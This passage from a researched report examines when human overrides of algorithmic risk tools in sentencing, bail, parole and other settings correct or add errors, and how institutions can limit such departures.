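No such reason is available for differences by race. In the online appendix to Stevenson and Doleac (2023), Black defendants received sentences about 27 percent longer than other defendants with the same risk score. The difference falls to 15 percent after also controlling for the sentence that Virginia's guidelines recommended, and to 12 percent among defendants with the same judge. It stays at about 12 percent after also controlling for a second risk estimate that uses race as a predictor, so it does not seem to come from judges correctly predicting more reoffending by Black defendants. Some of the difference may still reflect relevant facts missing from the data. But the guideline sentence depends on earlier charging decisions, so controlling for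 it may hide bias in Virginia, as it does in the federal studies.

The Stevenson and Doleac working paper traces part of this difference to lenient overrides. Among defendants with the highest risk scores, judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to spare Black defendants from jail or prison than white defendants with similar scores and guideline sentences. Among low-risk defendants, there was no statistically significant difference.

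Black defendants had higher risk scores on average, but the tool did not measurably widen the racial gap in sentencing statewide, probably because judges were already sentencing Black defendants more harshly. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate increase, and the gap grew in the courts that responded most to the scores. Strict compliance with the tool's recommendations would not clearly have narrowed the gap. Stevenson and Doleac simulate it in four ways in their appendix, because a recommendation to avoid jail or prison does not specify what sentence to give instead. If every low-risk defendant had served no time, sentences for Black defendants would have risen by about 18 percent relative to those for other defendants. The other three simulations showed no clear change, though the estimate in one favored Black defendants.

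Judges' leniency toward young defendants may have narrowed the racial gap somewhat. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that Black defendants in American criminal data tend to be younger than white ones, so a judge who discounts the points added for youth will help Black defendants more on average. A ban on overrides in Virginia would have removed that leniency, along with the harsher treatment of Black defendants compared with white defendants who had the same score.

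In Kentucky, judges' freedom to ignore the tool clearly widened the racial gap in bail decisions. Before the 2011 law, Black and white defendants with low or moderate risk scores avoided money bail at similar rates. In Albright's 2024 analysis of about 142,000 cases, the lenient recommendation raised that rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants but only 9.4 points for Black defendants. Across all risk levels, Black defendants ended up 9.3 points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail. The gap would have been 3.3 points if the recommendations alone had decided bail.

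Most of the racial difference in the recommendation's effect came from differences between judges. When Albright's analysis let the response to the law vary by judge, the racial difference shrank by three quarters and was no longer statistically significant. Judges whose defendants were mostly white followed the recommendation more often. The example below, with 1,000 defendants in each of two counties, shows how this produces a racial gap even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike.

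| County | White defendants | Black defendants | Increase in lenient bail for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsive judge | 950 | 50 | 20 points |
| Unresponsive judge | 600 | 400 | 5 points |
| Both counties, white defendants | 1,550 | – | 14 points |
| Both counties, Black defendants | – | 450 | 7 points |

Albright suggests that a recommendation protects judges politically, because the legislature shares the blame if a released defendant commits a crime, and that judges in racially mixed places may feel less protected. A later version, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright 2025), estimates that the recommendation by itself raised lenient bail by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases, which is consistent with judges wanting protection more than information. The racial explanation is less certain because the link between a judge's response and the share of Black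 defendants loses statistical significance once the comparison accounts for whether the county is rural. City judges may therefore have ignored the recommendation for reasons unrelated to race.

An audit that looked for racial differences in each judge's overrides would have found little wrong in most Kentucky courtrooms. Finding the racial gap requires comparing how often judges in different counties follow the same recommendation.

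## Whether people who override AI recommendations correct its errors

Judges in Kentucky and Virginia departed from their risk tools often and unevenly. To find out whether such overrides correct a tool's errors, researchers must compare what happened after each override with what would have happened without it, but they can usually observe only the first.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

In bail decisions, the selective labels problem is that we can't observe whether detained defendants would have committed misconduct if released. The table shows the extent of this problem in a large mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied, with figures scaled to 1,000 defendants. "Misconduct" means a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ended.

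| Algorithm's recommendation | Judge's decision | Defendants | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | 740 | 106 (14%) |
| Release | Detain | 100 | unknown |
| Detain | Release | 86 | 25 (29%) |
| Detain | Detain | 74 | unknown |

The 86 people whom judges released against the algorithm's advice had about twice the misconduct rate of the 740 in the first row, though 61 of them committed no misconduct. It is impossible to tell from the records how many of the 100 people detained against its advice would have committed misconduct if released. If none would have, following the algorithm every time would have led to 840 releases and 106 cases of misconduct, a rate of 12.6 percent. If all would have, the rate would have been 24.5 percent. The judges' own rate was 15.9 percent, so their overrides could have either lowered the misconduct rate or raised it. Using similarly extreme assumptions,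 Angelova and colleagues could conclude only that between 0 and 98 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm.

Selective labels also make it hard for judges to learn from experience. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a review of research on people working with AI, reports that people get better at judging their own accuracy and the AI's when they are told the correct answer after each case. A bail judge who wrongly detains someone never gets that answer. A judge who wrongly releases someone may not find out either, because a different judge usually handles the new arrest.

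### Comparing bail judges with an algorithm

Angelova and colleagues got around the problem by using the city bail court's schedule. Judges worked rotating shifts, day and night, so people arrested at the same time and place were assigned to judges almost at random. The researchers' 2023 working paper covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020.

Suppose one judge releases almost every defendant with a low risk score. Researchers can then see how nearly all of them behave after release. Because defendants are assigned to judges by chance, this judge's low-score defendants should resemble those of other judges, so their misconduct rate indicates what the rate would be if all low-score defendants were released. Where no judge released everyone, the researchers plotted the judges' misconduct rates against their release rates and extended the line to a release rate of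 100 percent. For all defendants together, this gave an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7 percent if the city had released everybody.

They repeated this at different score cutoffs to estimate the misconduct rate the algorithm would have produced at any release rate. This let them compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate.

About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, misconduct among the people they released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm, or about 300 extra offenses a year. An estimated 69 percent of the judges did worse than a lottery that released the same number of people. In the version of the study published in the *Review of Economic Studies*, Angelova and colleagues report the same main result and add that the remaining 10 percent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

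The averages support the lottery result. A lottery would release a cross-section of defendants, with a misconduct rate of about 14.7 percent. The people the judges released had a rate of 15.9 percent, so they were slightly riskier than the average defendant, and the people in jail were slightly safer. Releasing everyone would have lowered the misconduct rate but raised the number of cases from about 132 to 147 per 1,000 defendants, because more people would have been free.

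The 69 percent figure is imprecise, and the true share of judges could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 percent to nearly all. The 90 percent figure is firmer. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best case for judges beyond that point, at least 87 percent still did worse. The differences between judges also persisted over time. If a judge's early cases predicted a misconduct rate one point further above the algorithm's, the judge's later cases were on average about 0.7 points further above it.

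Different goals do not seem to explain why some judges did badly. The law in this city allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Some might have cared more about violent crime than about missed court dates, but the results were similar when the researchers counted only violent arrests or weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. The less accurate judges also did not seem to be giving up accuracy for racial fairness. Judges who beat the algorithm on accuracy were more likely to beat it on fairness too, meaning a smaller gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

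These judges had little chance to learn anything beyond the information the algorithm used. They generally decided from a written report before speaking to the defendant or a lawyer, then announced the decision in a video hearing that usually lasted less than five minutes. The report did contain some facts that the algorithm did not use, such as whether the defendant was homeless and whether a pretrial officer had raised a concern. A judge who questioned defendants at length would have more information that the algorithm lacked, and might make better overrides.

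### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues split the judges into two groups. The weaker group contained judges who were at least 90 percent likely to be worse than the algorithm, and the stronger group contained everyone else. The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and at similar risk scores, and they treated the facts in the algorithm's formula similarly.

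Stronger and weaker judges used facts outside the formula differently. Weaker judges were less likely than stronger ones to release defendants who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact was a strong predictor of misconduct. They were more likely to release defendants for whom a pretrial officer had noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to the community, although such factors did predict misconduct. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the stronger ones put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and ability to pay, and less on race.

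Weaker judges also reacted to cases that had nothing to do with the defendant in front of them. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, weaker judges had a release rate 5.6 points lower over the next four shifts, while the stronger judges' rate hardly changed. Another judge had usually made the earlier release decision, and the case revealed almost nothing about later defendants. *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, puts the largest drop among weaker judges at about 12 points. Across all judges, release rates were back to normal by the fourth shift, which suggests the judges had not learned anything lasting about risk.

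The stronger judges relied less on money bail and more on other conditions. For defendants with the same risk score, they were about 9 percentage points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions and 13 percentage points more likely to require supervision. Angelova and colleagues see this as a better use of private information. But part of the judges' success may come from the treatment or supervision itself, which could have kept some defendants out of trouble even if the judges predicted their behavior no better than the algorithm did.

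Experience, gender, race, political party and having a law degree did not distinguish the groups. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group, but a sample of only 62 judges is weak evidence about police officers in general.

### A randomized trial with a different result

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), by Kosuke Imai and colleagues, describes a randomized trial of the PSA, the nine-factor pretrial score, in Dane County, Wisconsin. A court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived, which in effect randomized whether the judge received the PSA report and its recommendation. The judge, who also had information beyond the PSA and its inputs, chose between cash bail and release on a signature alone.

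*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 1,891 first arrests from this trial. The table uses counts from a 2024 version of the paper.

| PSA recommendation and judge's decision | Judge saw the PSA | Judge did not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose signature release | 543 | 510 |
| Both chose cash bail | 173 | 149 |
| PSA cash bail, judge signature release | 162 | 195 |
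| PSA signature release, judge cash bail | 70 | 89 |
| Share of decisions that matched | 75.5% | 69.9% |

The 30 percent departure rate that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give for this trial matches the last column, where the judge never saw the recommendation, so it measures disagreement rather than overriding. When the judge saw the recommendation, the rate was 24.5 percent. Seeing the advice therefore reduced departures by less than six points, and most of the agreement would have occurred without it.

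Selective labels are a problem here too, because nobody knows how people given cash bail would have behaved if released on a signature. Randomization still lets researchers compare error rates with and without the tool. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants, of whom 700 would stay out of trouble on signature release. If the judge releases 600 of those 700 with the tool and 580 without it, the tool has reduced needless cash bail from 120 cases to 100. Researchers can count the 600 and the 580 but not the 700. They can still calculate the reduction of 20, because randomization makes the unknown number about the same in both groups, so it cancels out when they subtract.

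Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the judge's error rate when the PSA was available. They also estimated how the PSA would have done alone. The data give only a range of possible answers, but it was narrow enough to show that the PSA would have made more errors than the judge, mainly through needless cash bail. The judge's departures therefore seem to have corrected more errors than they caused, the opposite of the result in the mid-Atlantic city. The researchers used interim data and present the results as an illustration of their method, so the final analysis could differ.

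Part of the conflict comes from how the two studies measure errors. The PSA recommendation was cash bail in 36 percent of the Dane County cases, and the judge imposed it in 25 percent. If needless bail and misconduct after release count equally as errors, cash bail is justified only when the risk of misconduct is above 50 percent, and few defendants are that risky. In the mid-Atlantic city, even defendants released against a recommendation to detain had a misconduct rate of only about 29 percent. A local recommendation grid that is too strict can therefore produce many errors even if the scores it uses rank defendants well. The example below imagines 100 defendants, of whom 15 would get into trouble if released.

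| Who decides | Cash bail | Needless bail | Trouble after release | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool with a strict grid | 36 | 27 | 6 | 33 |
| Judge | 25 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Tool at the judge's rate | 25 | 18 | 8 | 26 |

Both studies could be right about the same judge. A judge could make fewer errors than the tool with its strict grid, as in Dane County, but more than the tool would make at the judge's own release rate, as in the mid-Atlantic city. Ben-Michael and colleagues include disagreements about how many people to release, which Angelova and colleagues deliberately remove. If the Dane County judge was mainly correcting an overly strict grid, the county could get the same benefit by changing the grid.

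### Hiring, heart treatment and parole

Employers face selective labels as well, because they never see how a rejected applicant would have done the job. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, who found that hiring managers with high override rates made worse hires. This suggests that the managers often had poor reasons for passing over high-scoring applicants. The bail study found no such link between judges' override rates and their performance.

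Abaluck and colleagues studied departures from treatment guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to strokes. According to Angelova and colleagues' summary, measurable differences in how much patients stood to benefit did not justify most of the departures, and many physicians' decisions were no better than random. Facts that physicians may have known but the data did not include, such as a patient's tendency to fall, probably do not explain most departures. If they did, at least some of the benefit should have appeared in the patients' results.

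Finkelstein and colleagues, however, found that physicians and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do. This suggests that departures are not mostly mistakes, since people with a doctor in the family would presumably make fewer of them. They may have expert knowledge that justifies the exceptions, although doctors can also be overconfident about their own health. Angelova and colleagues caution in a 2022 draft that earlier studies like these cannot measure discretion's overall effect on the accuracy of decisions.

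Parole officers in Georgia can override a tool that recommends how closely to supervise people released from prison. The tool gives each person a risk score from 1 to 10 and recommends standard supervision for scores up to 5, high supervision for 6 to 8, and specialized supervision for 9 and 10. In *Striking a Balance*, Assamidanov and Powell (2023) studied 8,352 people released between 2013 and 2015 whose scores were near a cutoff. Powell worked for the agency that supervised them.

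| Officer's decision | People on parole | Average earlier arrests for violence | Average years in prison | Arrested again within three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the tool | 6,157 | 0.92 | 1.7 | 62% |
| Raised supervision | 1,254 | 1.32 | 2.5 | 55% |
| Lowered supervision | 941 | 0.98 | 1.8 | 63% |

The people whose supervision officers raised had more violence on record but fewer drug and property arrests, so these raw rates cannot show the effect of the overrides. Assamidanov and Powell therefore compared people with similar scores who had been assigned by chance to different officers. They concluded that raising supervision above the recommended level reduced new arrests, while lowering it had no significant effect.

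The first result could have occurred even if officers were no better than the tool at choosing whom to watch. If closer supervision prevents arrests among parolees in general, an officer who picked extra people at random would also have reduced arrests. The officers' judgment adds something only if the people they chose benefited more than others with the same score would have. The second result is useful to an agency with limited staff because the lenient overrides saved officers' time without a detectable increase in arrests. However, with 941 such cases, the study could have missed a modest increase.

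### Errors that people can recognize

Staff on a child maltreatment hotline used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate, and for a time a software fault caused some of the scores they saw to be miscalculated. Because Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) knew which scores were wrong, they could test whether staff noticed without waiting for outcomes or being hindered by selective labels. They found that decisions moved closer to the tool's assessments overall after it was introduced, but that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong.

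*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) notes that staff did this even though overriding required a supervisor's approval. Hotline staff hear the allegation as well as see the score. If a caller describes serious injuries and the score shows very low risk, the mismatch may be enough to make staff doubt the score.

Lee and colleagues also cite Sele and Chugunova, who found that people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate. Suppose a system makes 100 large errors and 300 small ones, and a monitor corrects 10 percent of the large errors and 30 percent of the small ones. The monitor has corrected 100 errors, but 90 of the 100 large ones remain. A monitor who has nothing to compare with a recommendation may be unable to tell that it is far off.

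Most errors in risk prediction also differ from a miscalculated score because they can occur even when the risk estimate is correct. In the mid-Atlantic city, 106 of the 740 people whom both the algorithm and the judge wanted to release got into trouble. The algorithm may have been right that each of the 740 had about a 14 percent risk. Detaining one of them at random would prevent misconduct about one time in seven and needlessly jail someone the other six times. To do better, a judge needs a fact that separates the 106 from the rest. Staff who reliably catch software faults may have no such fact in ordinary cases, so their success with those faults is weak evidence that they can correct errors in risk prediction.

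In a field experiment at a selective American university, Lee and colleagues tested what happens when two reasonable algorithms disagree. The university showed its admissions officers a score from 1 to 10 for each applicant. The researchers built two models that were similarly accurate overall but gave different scores to more than 70 percent of applicants. They randomly assigned which model's score the officer saw for each of 19,545 applications in the 2021–22 cycle. Applicants were not meaningfully more likely to be admitted when the officer saw the higher of their two scores, even when the models disagreed by a lot.

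The officers thus protected applicants from an arbitrary choice of model. They may have done so by giving little weight to all scores, including accurate ones. The university introduced the scores partly to keep busy officers from overlooking strong applicants, and the experiment cannot show whether that worked. Admissions decisions also have no agreed right answer, so nobody can count how many errors the officers corrected.

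### What people know and how good the tool is

Overseers in most of these settings have some private information, but its value varies a great deal. Angelova and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI predictions helped radiologists make more correct decisions on average only when the radiologists also had contextual information about the patient. In a randomized trial at Georgia State University, advisers used an algorithm that flagged students who might need help. Lee and colleagues report that about two-thirds of the advisers' interventions plausibly drew on context the algorithm did not have. An adviser who knows that a student has just lost a job has a much better reason to depart from a score than a bail judge who sees that a defendant has an out-of-state address.

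In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-welfare staff who looked at each case as a whole narrowed a racial gap in investigations. Lee and colleagues report that the gap between Black and white children was 20 percent under the algorithm alone and 9 percent with the staff's decisions. This suggests that staff used the score selectively rather than departing from it at random. A smaller gap does not by itself mean fewer errors, because staff could narrow it by missing children who needed help.

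A weak tool leaves more errors for people to correct. Researchers often measure a risk tool by its AUC (area under the curve). This is the chance that the tool gave a higher score to a randomly chosen defendant who got into trouble after release than to one who did not, with ties counted as half. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools with values from 0.64 to 0.73, which means the tools put roughly three in ten such pairs in the wrong order.

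A well-informed person should be able to improve on tools this imprecise, but most of the mid-Atlantic judges did not, so a tool's weakness does not guarantee that overrides will help. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), a review of experiments, found that people with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. This average covers very different tasks, so it does not rule out the kind of success that the best bail judges had, but it is a reason to test a particular combination before relying on it.

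None of these field studies tested people who could override a current large language model. The Dane County researchers did compare the judge with a language model deciding the bail cases by itself, and found that the model would have made more errors. That result was in the October 2024 version of their paper, so the model is at least two years old and the result is a poor guide to the models of late 2026. A newer model could also read the charge description and the pretrial officer's notes, which counted as the judge's private information only because the older algorithm did not use them. The judge would still have the advantage of knowing facts that nobody had written down, but a judge who decides before meeting the defendant knows few of them.

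## Rules on who may depart, on what grounds, how far and with what reasons

Overrides help when some people make them and do harm when others do, so an institution may want to permit only the overrides likely to help. It can limit who may depart from a recommendation, in which cases, on what grounds, in which direction and how far. It can also require reasons. Most of these limits have been tried in federal sentencing.

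### A different case or a wrong recommendation

While the guidelines were binding, the U.S. Code generally let a judge leave the range only for a fact that made the case more or less serious and that the Sentencing Commission had "not adequately taken into consideration". A fact could qualify because the guidelines left out facts of that kind or because this one was extreme. To decide what the Commission had considered, judges could look only at its guidelines, policy statements and official commentary. If a guideline added levels for injuring a victim, for example, an ordinary injury would not justify a sentence above the range, because the added levels already covered it, but an unusually cruel one might.

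The test works well for facts the recommender left out, such as the broken leg, and it keeps people from counting the same fact twice. A bail judge who treats a 22-year-old as riskier because of youth is counting age again, since the PSA score already includes it. Under a similar rule for the PSA, the judge could override only for a fact outside the nine that produce the score, or for an extreme version of one of them. Anyone could check an override against the published scoring rules. The rule would be harder to apply to a language model that was given the whole case file. Its recommendation in some sense already takes every written fact into account, and nobody can easily tell whether it does so adequately, so only unwritten facts would clearly qualify.

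The test did not allow a departure when the Commission had considered something and got it wrong. The best-known example was the 100-to-1 ratio between powder and crack cocaine, which led to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kimbrough v. United States* (2007). Derrick Kimbrough pleaded guilty to dealing in crack and powder cocaine and to having a gun. He was accountable for 56 grams of crack and 92 grams of powder, which gave a range of 228 to 270 months. If all the cocaine had been powder, the range would have been 97 to 106 months. The judge criticized the "disproportionate and unjust effect" of the crack guidelines and imposed 180 months, the lowest sentence the statutes allowed. An appeals court rejected the sentence because it held that disagreement with the ratio could never justify a variance, but the Supreme Court reversed.

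A judge may depart because he or she thinks the defendant differs from others with the same range, or thinks the range is wrong for all of them. The Court expected departures for unusual defendants to deserve the most respect, because the sentencing judge is in the best position to find the facts. Judging the range itself is closer to the Commission's work, which normally draws on data about past sentences, so the Court suggested that appeals judges might look more closely when a judge rejects the range in an ordinary case solely because it seems wrong. It saw no need for closer review in crack cases, because the Commission had taken the ratio from a 1986 statute instead of studying past sentences, and had later criticized it. In *Spears v. United States*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2009) confirmed that a judge may depart solely because of disagreement with the ratio, even if nothing about the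 defendant is unusual.

### Who should decide that a recommendation is wrong for everyone

Whoever maintains a recommendation can usually judge how well it works across all cases better than any one user can. Suppose a tool puts the risk of a complication at 20 percent for a certain type of patient. A physician who has seen the complication in only 3 of 30 such patients may conclude that the true risk is 10 percent. But even if the tool is right, a physician with 30 such patients will see three or fewer complications about one time in eight. A hospital with 3,000 such patients could determine whether the risk is closer to 10 or 20 percent. It could also change the advice for every physician at once, whereas physicians making their own adjustments would replace one shared error with many different thresholds.

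However, the maintainer may know about an error and be unable to fix it. In 1995 the Commission proposed to treat crack and powder equally, and Congress rejected the change. The Commission recommended a lower ratio in 1997 and again in 2002, and Congress took no action. In 2007 the Commission made a modest change of its own, after twelve years in which judges had received a recommendation it no longer defended. Crack sentences had been three to six times as long as powder sentences for the same weight, and the change reduced this to two to five times.

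*Kimbrough* supports a middle position, in which staff who think a recommendation is wrong for a whole class of cases should normally report the problem and keep following the recommendation in ordinary cases. They should have more freedom to act on their disagreement when nobody ever tested the recommendation, or when its maintainer has concluded that it is wrong but has not changed it. For example, a risk threshold that a hospital took from a vendor and never checked on its own patients lacks the authority of a guideline built on evidence. The hospital may not have even the weak evidence that the physician has from 30 patients.

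### Which direction and how far

A power to stop an action is narrower than a power to substitute another one. A programmer who can only refuse a command cannot introduce a new mistake, and a needless refusal usually causes only a short delay. Limiting overseers to refusal works where doing nothing is safe. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a ration shop in India that denied someone food under Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system, with no identifiable person effectively responsible for the denial. Somebody there needed the power to hand over the food, and a power to stop would not have helped because the refusal itself caused the harm.

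Some rules let people depart in only one direction. When the federal sentencing guidelines were binding, the U.S. Sentencing Commission let judges raise sentences for crimes against children and sexual offenses on the general ground that a case involved a circumstance it had not considered, but did not let them lower sentences on that ground. An agency could let its staff raise a risk level but never reduce it. This guards against careless leniency, but mistakes in the permitted direction accumulate. If three successive reviewers each wrongly raise 5 percent of the low ratings they see, and nobody may lower a rating, about 14 percent of low-risk people end up rated too high.

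A rule that allows departures only toward stricter decisions may also add to a bias that people already have. As McKay points out, a lender's or bail judge's mistake becomes visible only after a lenient decision. This gives staff a reason to be too strict even without such a rule. In Georgia, the rule would have blocked the 941 decisions by parole officers to lower supervision. Those decisions saved staff time without a detectable increase in arrests.

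Limits on the size of a departure let people adjust a recommendation without abandoning it. A mandatory minimum is one such limit, and the judge in *Kimbrough* went four years below the recommended range and stopped at the minimum. But floors and caps can lead to very different results in nearly identical cases. At the time, 50 grams of crack carried a minimum of ten years and 49 grams a minimum of five. The government warned that a judge who rejected the crack-to-powder ratio might give a much lower sentence for 49 grams but could not do so for 50. The Court replied that judges could take such cliffs into account. However, a judge cannot go below the ten-year minimum, so the only way to narrow the gap is to give the 49-gram defendant a longer sentence than the judge thinks right.

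A cap also blocks the best-justified departures when they need to be large. In the broken-leg example, the researcher should lower the estimate from 90 percent to near zero, but a ten-point cap would only let them lower it to 80 percent.

An employer can limit the size of departures less openly by setting a target for the average. Suppose software recommends 14 days of nursing care for each of ten patients, and a case manager must keep the group's average within 3 percent of that. This allows about 4 extra days across the group. If one patient needs 24 days, the case manager has to take almost 6 days in total from the other nine, even though their needs haven't changed. The case manager may formally depart in every case, but each departure uses up part of a shared allowance.

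### Freedom for some people and not others

An institution can give more freedom to people whose past overrides were good. Skill at overriding seems to persist, as it did among the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city, but identifying who has it takes a long time. Suppose overriding helps when the reviewer is right more than half the time. Telling a reviewer who is right 60 percent of the time from one who is guessing takes about 100 overrides with known results. A reviewer who departs from 3 percent of recommendations needs more than 3,000 decisions to produce that many, and by then the AI system may have changed. The wait is longer where selective labels hide many of the results. A reviewer who wants a good record can also override only in easy cases and leave the hard ones to the AI.

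Job titles and confidence are quicker to check but less reliable. In the mid-Atlantic city, experience and a law degree did not distinguish the stronger judges from the weaker ones.

Another option is to require a second person's agreement. One of the grounds the U.S. Code (2020) listed for a lower sentence was help in prosecuting someone else, and a judge could use it only "on motion of the Government". The prosecutor knows better than the judge how useful the help was. But prosecutors in different districts made this motion at very different rates, so requiring their agreement introduced another source of disparity. Judges can now reward cooperation without a motion by granting a variance, but they still need the motion to go below a mandatory minimum on this ground.

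Requiring a second person to approve overrides improves decisions only if that person can tell good overrides from bad ones. Suppose staff propose 100 overrides, of which 60 would correct an error and 40 would create one.

| Who approves | Good overrides approved | Bad overrides approved | Net errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, all go ahead | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Supervisor who knows the case | 54 | 20 | 34 |
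| Supervisor who sees only the file | 36 | 24 | 12 |

The supervisor in the last row approves 60 percent of both kinds, because the file does not contain what the staff member saw. Private information is the best reason for an override and the hardest to prove to someone who wasn't there. Getting a signature also takes effort, so staff may stop proposing overrides they are unsure about. However, staff on the child maltreatment hotline still rejected miscalculated scores even though they needed a supervisor's approval to do so.

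### Freedom only where the AI is uncertain

Many AI systems can report how confident they are, and an institution could let people override only when confidence is low. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, 800 with high confidence and 200 with low confidence. It is wrong in 2 percent of the high-confidence cases and 20 percent of the low-confidence ones. Staff reject half of the wrong recommendations they see and 10 percent of the right ones.

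| Where staff may override | Errors corrected | Errors created | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 | 0 | 56 |
| Only in the 200 uncertain cases | 20 | 16 | 52 |
| In all 1,000 cases | 28 | 94 | 122 |

The same staff reduce errors when they may override only the uncertain cases, but more than double them when they may override any case. Limiting overrides to uncertain cases depends on the AI's confidence being accurate. If a software fault makes 100 confident recommendations wrong, staff would normally catch half of them, but the rule forbids them to act. An institution that adopts it therefore needs a way for staff to report an absurd recommendation in a confident case and pause the decision.

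It is also unclear what should count as uncertain. In the college admissions experiment, Lee and colleagues used two models that differed only in their training data. One learned from one earlier year of applications and the other from two. If the university had treated any difference between the models' scores as uncertainty, 73 percent of applications would have qualified, compared with about 21 percent if it had required a gap of at least three points on the ten-point scale. The models disagreed least about the applicants with the highest and lowest scores and most about those in the middle, where human judgment matters most.

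The officers in that experiment saw one score, with no warning that another model disagreed, and no score automatically admitted or eliminated anyone. Showing them the higher score raised the admission rate by 0.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The data do not rule out an increase of about one point, which would be substantial because only about 4 percent of the applicants whose two scores differed got in. Still, the officers' full freedom to depart from the score seems to have kept most of the arbitrary difference between the models from affecting decisions. If the university had decided automatically by score whenever one model was confident, an applicant's admission could have depended on how many years of data the researchers had used.

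A system can also withhold its advice in some cases and leave the person to decide alone. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested how this affects people's response to the advice they do get. In an online experiment, 455 people made eight personal finance decisions. They chose an option, saw the AI's advice and could then change their choice. They never learned whether they had been right. The AI gave one group no advice on two of the middle tasks and advised the other group on all eight. Both groups received advice on the last two tasks, and the researchers measured how often people then switched to the recommended option.

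| Participants' view of their own financial skill | AI always advised | AI sometimes withheld advice |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30 percent or so | 38% switched | 53% switched |
| Everyone else | 73% switched | 68% switched |

People who considered themselves skilled became more willing to accept advice after the AI had sometimes stayed silent. They reported less mental effort, which the researchers think explains much of the increase. Everyone else became less willing to accept advice. That drop could be due to chance, but because this group made up about three quarters of the sample, it roughly canceled out the increase overall.

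The experiment is only indirect evidence for limiting freedom according to uncertainty. The AI withheld advice at random, although participants had read that it would advise when its input was judged beneficial. When it would have been silent, the comparison group instead got two recommendations to switch to another good option, which may have been tiresome for participants who had already chosen well. Each task had two good answers, and the AI sometimes recommended the one the participant had not picked, so switching did not always improve the answer. Even so, exploratory results suggest that self-described experts became more accurate. An institution whose experts ignore good advice might therefore get them to accept more of it by advising less often, but it should expect novices to react differently.

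### What a reasons form records

A federal judge who departs must also explain why on a form, the U.S. Courts' *Statement of Reasons* (2025). The page on departures has about 50 boxes, including family ties, military service, remorse, time served and the need to deter crime. One box reads "Policy Disagreement with the Guidelines" and has a line for details, so a judge can record an objection to the range separately from facts about the defendant. The completed form is not public, but the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2025 Sourcebook* explains that each court must send it to the Commission within 30 days of the judgment.

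The boxes make it possible to count reasons across tens of thousands of cases, but a tick explains little about any one case. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *A Step-by-Step Guide to Completing the SOR Form* (2025) tells judges to check every box that applies. A judge who ticks "family ties", "remorse" and "just punishment" has not shown which of the three mattered or how many months each was worth. A judge who thinks all drug sentences are too long can tick "just punishment" instead of "policy disagreement", and that objection to the guidelines will then go uncounted. Some judges leave the reasons blank, and the Commission still counts those sentences as below the range.

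A form can also become out of date as the law changes. In *United States v. Pruitt* (2016), the Second Circuit upheld a sentence but urged the Commission and the judges' national policy body to amend the form to match the law. If a form leaves out a permitted reason, people may choose the nearest box, and some may conclude that the reason is not allowed.

A judge who stays within the sentencing range has less to fill in on the form and must give reasons only if the range is more than 24 months wide. This creates a slight bias toward the recommendation. An AI tool that lets users accept a recommendation with one click but requires a paragraph to override it creates a much stronger bias, particularly among users who have hundreds of cases a day. An institution could reduce this bias by asking for a short reason in a random sample of cases where people followed the advice, which would also show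 who had looked at the case.

### Why listed grounds fell out of use

Detailed rules on departures may do little if people can go around them, as judges could with the Commission's list of departure grounds. Until November 2025, judges were supposed to calculate the range, consider the departures listed in the Manual and then consider the broader factors in the statute. After *Booker*, a judge could skip to the broader factors and reach the same sentence through a variance. Variances became even easier to use in 2008, when the Supreme Court held in *Irizarry v. United States* that judges did not have to give advance notice of a variance, though they did for a departure. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2025 Amendments in Brief* (2025) says that this ruling deepened the shift away from departures.

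In fiscal year 2024, judges granted variances in 32 percent of cases and departures in 4 percent, according to the National Law Review's *2025 Update to the U.S. Sentencing Guidelines* (2025). The departure figure seems to leave out cooperation and early-disposition cases, which made up most listed departures. The Commission removed the middle step, departures, and kept the deleted grounds in an appendix. Much of the old list, which once limited what judges could do, also survives as boxes on the reasons form, where it mainly helps judges describe their decisions.

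Two former grounds for departure remain in the Manual in a different form. The Manual now says that a sentence below the range "may be appropriate" for a defendant who helped the authorities. Early disposition is now part of the calculation, where the judge can use it to lower the offense level, so a sentence that used to count as a departure can now fall within a lower range. Early disposition accounted for about 6 percent of cases in fiscal year 2025, so the share of sentences within range could rise by several percentage points even if no defendant's sentence changes.

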